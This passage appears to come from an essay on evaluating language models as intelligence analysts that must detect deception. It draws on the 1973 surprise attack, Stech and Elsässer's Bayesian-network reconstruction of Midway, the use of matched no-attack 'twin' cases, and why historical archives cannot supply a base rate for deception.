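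The reader that recognizes the story looks almost perfect on the attack case alone, but does worse than any other reader on the pair because it also predicts war in the twin, where none comes. A model that has learned to suspect every exercise would fail in the same way. The twin therefore exposes both memory and indiscriminate suspicion, even if the model's output never mentions recognizing the case.

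If only one build-up in ten ended in an attack, a reader who expected another exercise and put the chance of attack at 10% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but would still be badly surprised one time in ten. So one famous surprise doesn't prove that the analysts of 1973 were overconfident, particularly as the published judgments contain no probabilities. The review found their conclusions "starkly" wrong but accepted that the evidence had not been conclusive.

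One pair isn't enough to measure a model's calibration gap either. That would take hundreds of usable pairs, as in an ordinary test, and there probably aren't that many in the historical record. A few dozen would still be enough to show whether a model makes a particular mistake, such as ignoring the evacuation of the families.

### Midway Revisited

Stech and Elsässer (2004) had already tried something similar in *Midway Revisited*, though they were testing a method of analysis rather than a model. They asked whether better analysis could have warned the Japanese navy of the American ambush at Midway in 1942. Japan planned to seize Midway Island and destroy the American carriers that came to retake it. American codebreakers had pieced together more than 90% of the plan, and the carriers were already waiting near Midway while false radio traffic suggested they were still in the Southwest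 Pacific. American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

The method extends the analysis of competing hypotheses. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how likely it would be if a hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. The second estimate is needed because a deceiver can supply evidence that fits a hypothesis but would often appear even if the hypothesis were false. Software combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that it updates as evidence arrives.

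Stech and Elsässer took three hypotheses that the Japanese had raised and gave each a starting probability, leaving 1% for anything else. They then entered the evidence available by each date.

| What the Americans would do | Starting probability | April 1942 | May 1942 | June 3, 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be surprised, then send carriers to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Be surprised and not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
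| Wait near Midway in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

Some of the most useful evidence was negative. Japanese radio intelligence kept placing the American carriers in the South Pacific, but no Japanese aircraft sighted them there after May 17. In *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, McNaught (2011) found that including negative evidence improved performance in this kind of analysis.

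The result is impressive but fragile. A rise from 9% to 98% means that the evidence as a whole was about 500 times as likely if the Americans were planning an ambush as if they were not. Yet when Stech and Elsässer simply counted the items of evidence, 9 favored the ambush and 7 opposed it, while 8 favored the plan the Japanese expected and 9 opposed it. Almost all of the network's certainty must therefore come from the likelihoods, which Stech and Elsässer supplied themselves, knowing how the battle had ended.

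Small errors in those estimates can compound. Suppose there are fifteen independent pieces of evidence, each judged 1.5 times as likely if an ambush is coming as if one isn't. Together they raise the probability of an ambush from 9% to 98%. If the fair figure for each piece was 1.2, the final probability should be only 60%. Few people could tell 1.2 from 1.5 by intuition, and someone who knows about the ambush will tend to choose the higher number.

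The list of evidence also has problems. The simple counts include a sighting of the American carriers on the morning of June 4, when the battle had already begun. Without it, the count for the ambush is 8 to 7 and the count for the expected plan is 8 to 8. The list also includes a June 2 estimate by the naval staff in Tokyo that the Americans might have discovered the plan and sent carriers to ambush the Japanese force, which is an analyst's conclusion rather than a new observation. The Japanese carriers never received that message, and the next day they estimated that no enemy carriers were near. A fair reconstruction therefore has to specify who had the evidence.

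The most important omission is a matching case with no ambush. Suppose the American carriers really had stayed in the South Pacific. Midway's defenders might still have extended their air patrols from 500 to 700 miles because they were nervous, and might still have shot down Japanese reconnaissance aircraft. If the network put the probability of an ambush at 90% in that case too, its 98% in the real one would mean little. Stech and Elsässer report no such comparison, so their study shows that the method could have made a strong case for an ambush, but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

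A language model could now supply the likelihoods without some of these weaknesses, if testers disguised the battle and didn't tell the model which items came from the real case and which from a twin. The network would still treat related items as independent unless someone added the dependencies between them.

### Why the archive can't supply a rate

Historians mostly learn of deceptions that worked, such as Fortitude and most of the cases in Whaley's collection. Bruce examined eight major American intelligence failures, including October 1973 and India's tests, and found that denial had contributed to all eight and deception to six. Because all eight cases were failures, these figures don't show how often analysts face deception or how often it succeeds.

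Suppose American analysts made 1,000 major assessments over the same years. Adversaries might have tried deception six times and succeeded every time, or tried it 60 times and succeeded only six times. Either history would produce the same six deceptions among the eight failures, but deception would affect 0.6% of assessments in the first case and 6% in the second. The invented model described earlier, with a gap of 1 point on honest files and 47 points on planted ones, would have an overall gap of about 1.3 points in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

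Failed deceptions would help to fill the gap and make good test cases, because they are less likely to appear in models' training data. In 1990 Libya faked a fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta by painting burn marks on the walls and burning tires to make smoke. A CIA analyst who had just taken a course on deception used the analysis of competing hypotheses to determine that the plant was undamaged. But Bruce recalls that publishing the discovery was controversial, because it revealed that the agency had been wrong to believe in the fire. Agencies therefore have a reason to keep quiet even about the deceptions they detect.

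A famous case can still show that a model has a weakness that a real deceiver once exploited. The model has this weakness if it doesn't recognize the disguised file and is 95% sure that the exercise is harmless, whether or not the families leave. An agency that wants to estimate how often it will meet such a deceiver would have to draw files at random from its own records, including the many in which nothing happened. Even that sample would count undiscovered deceptions as honest cases.
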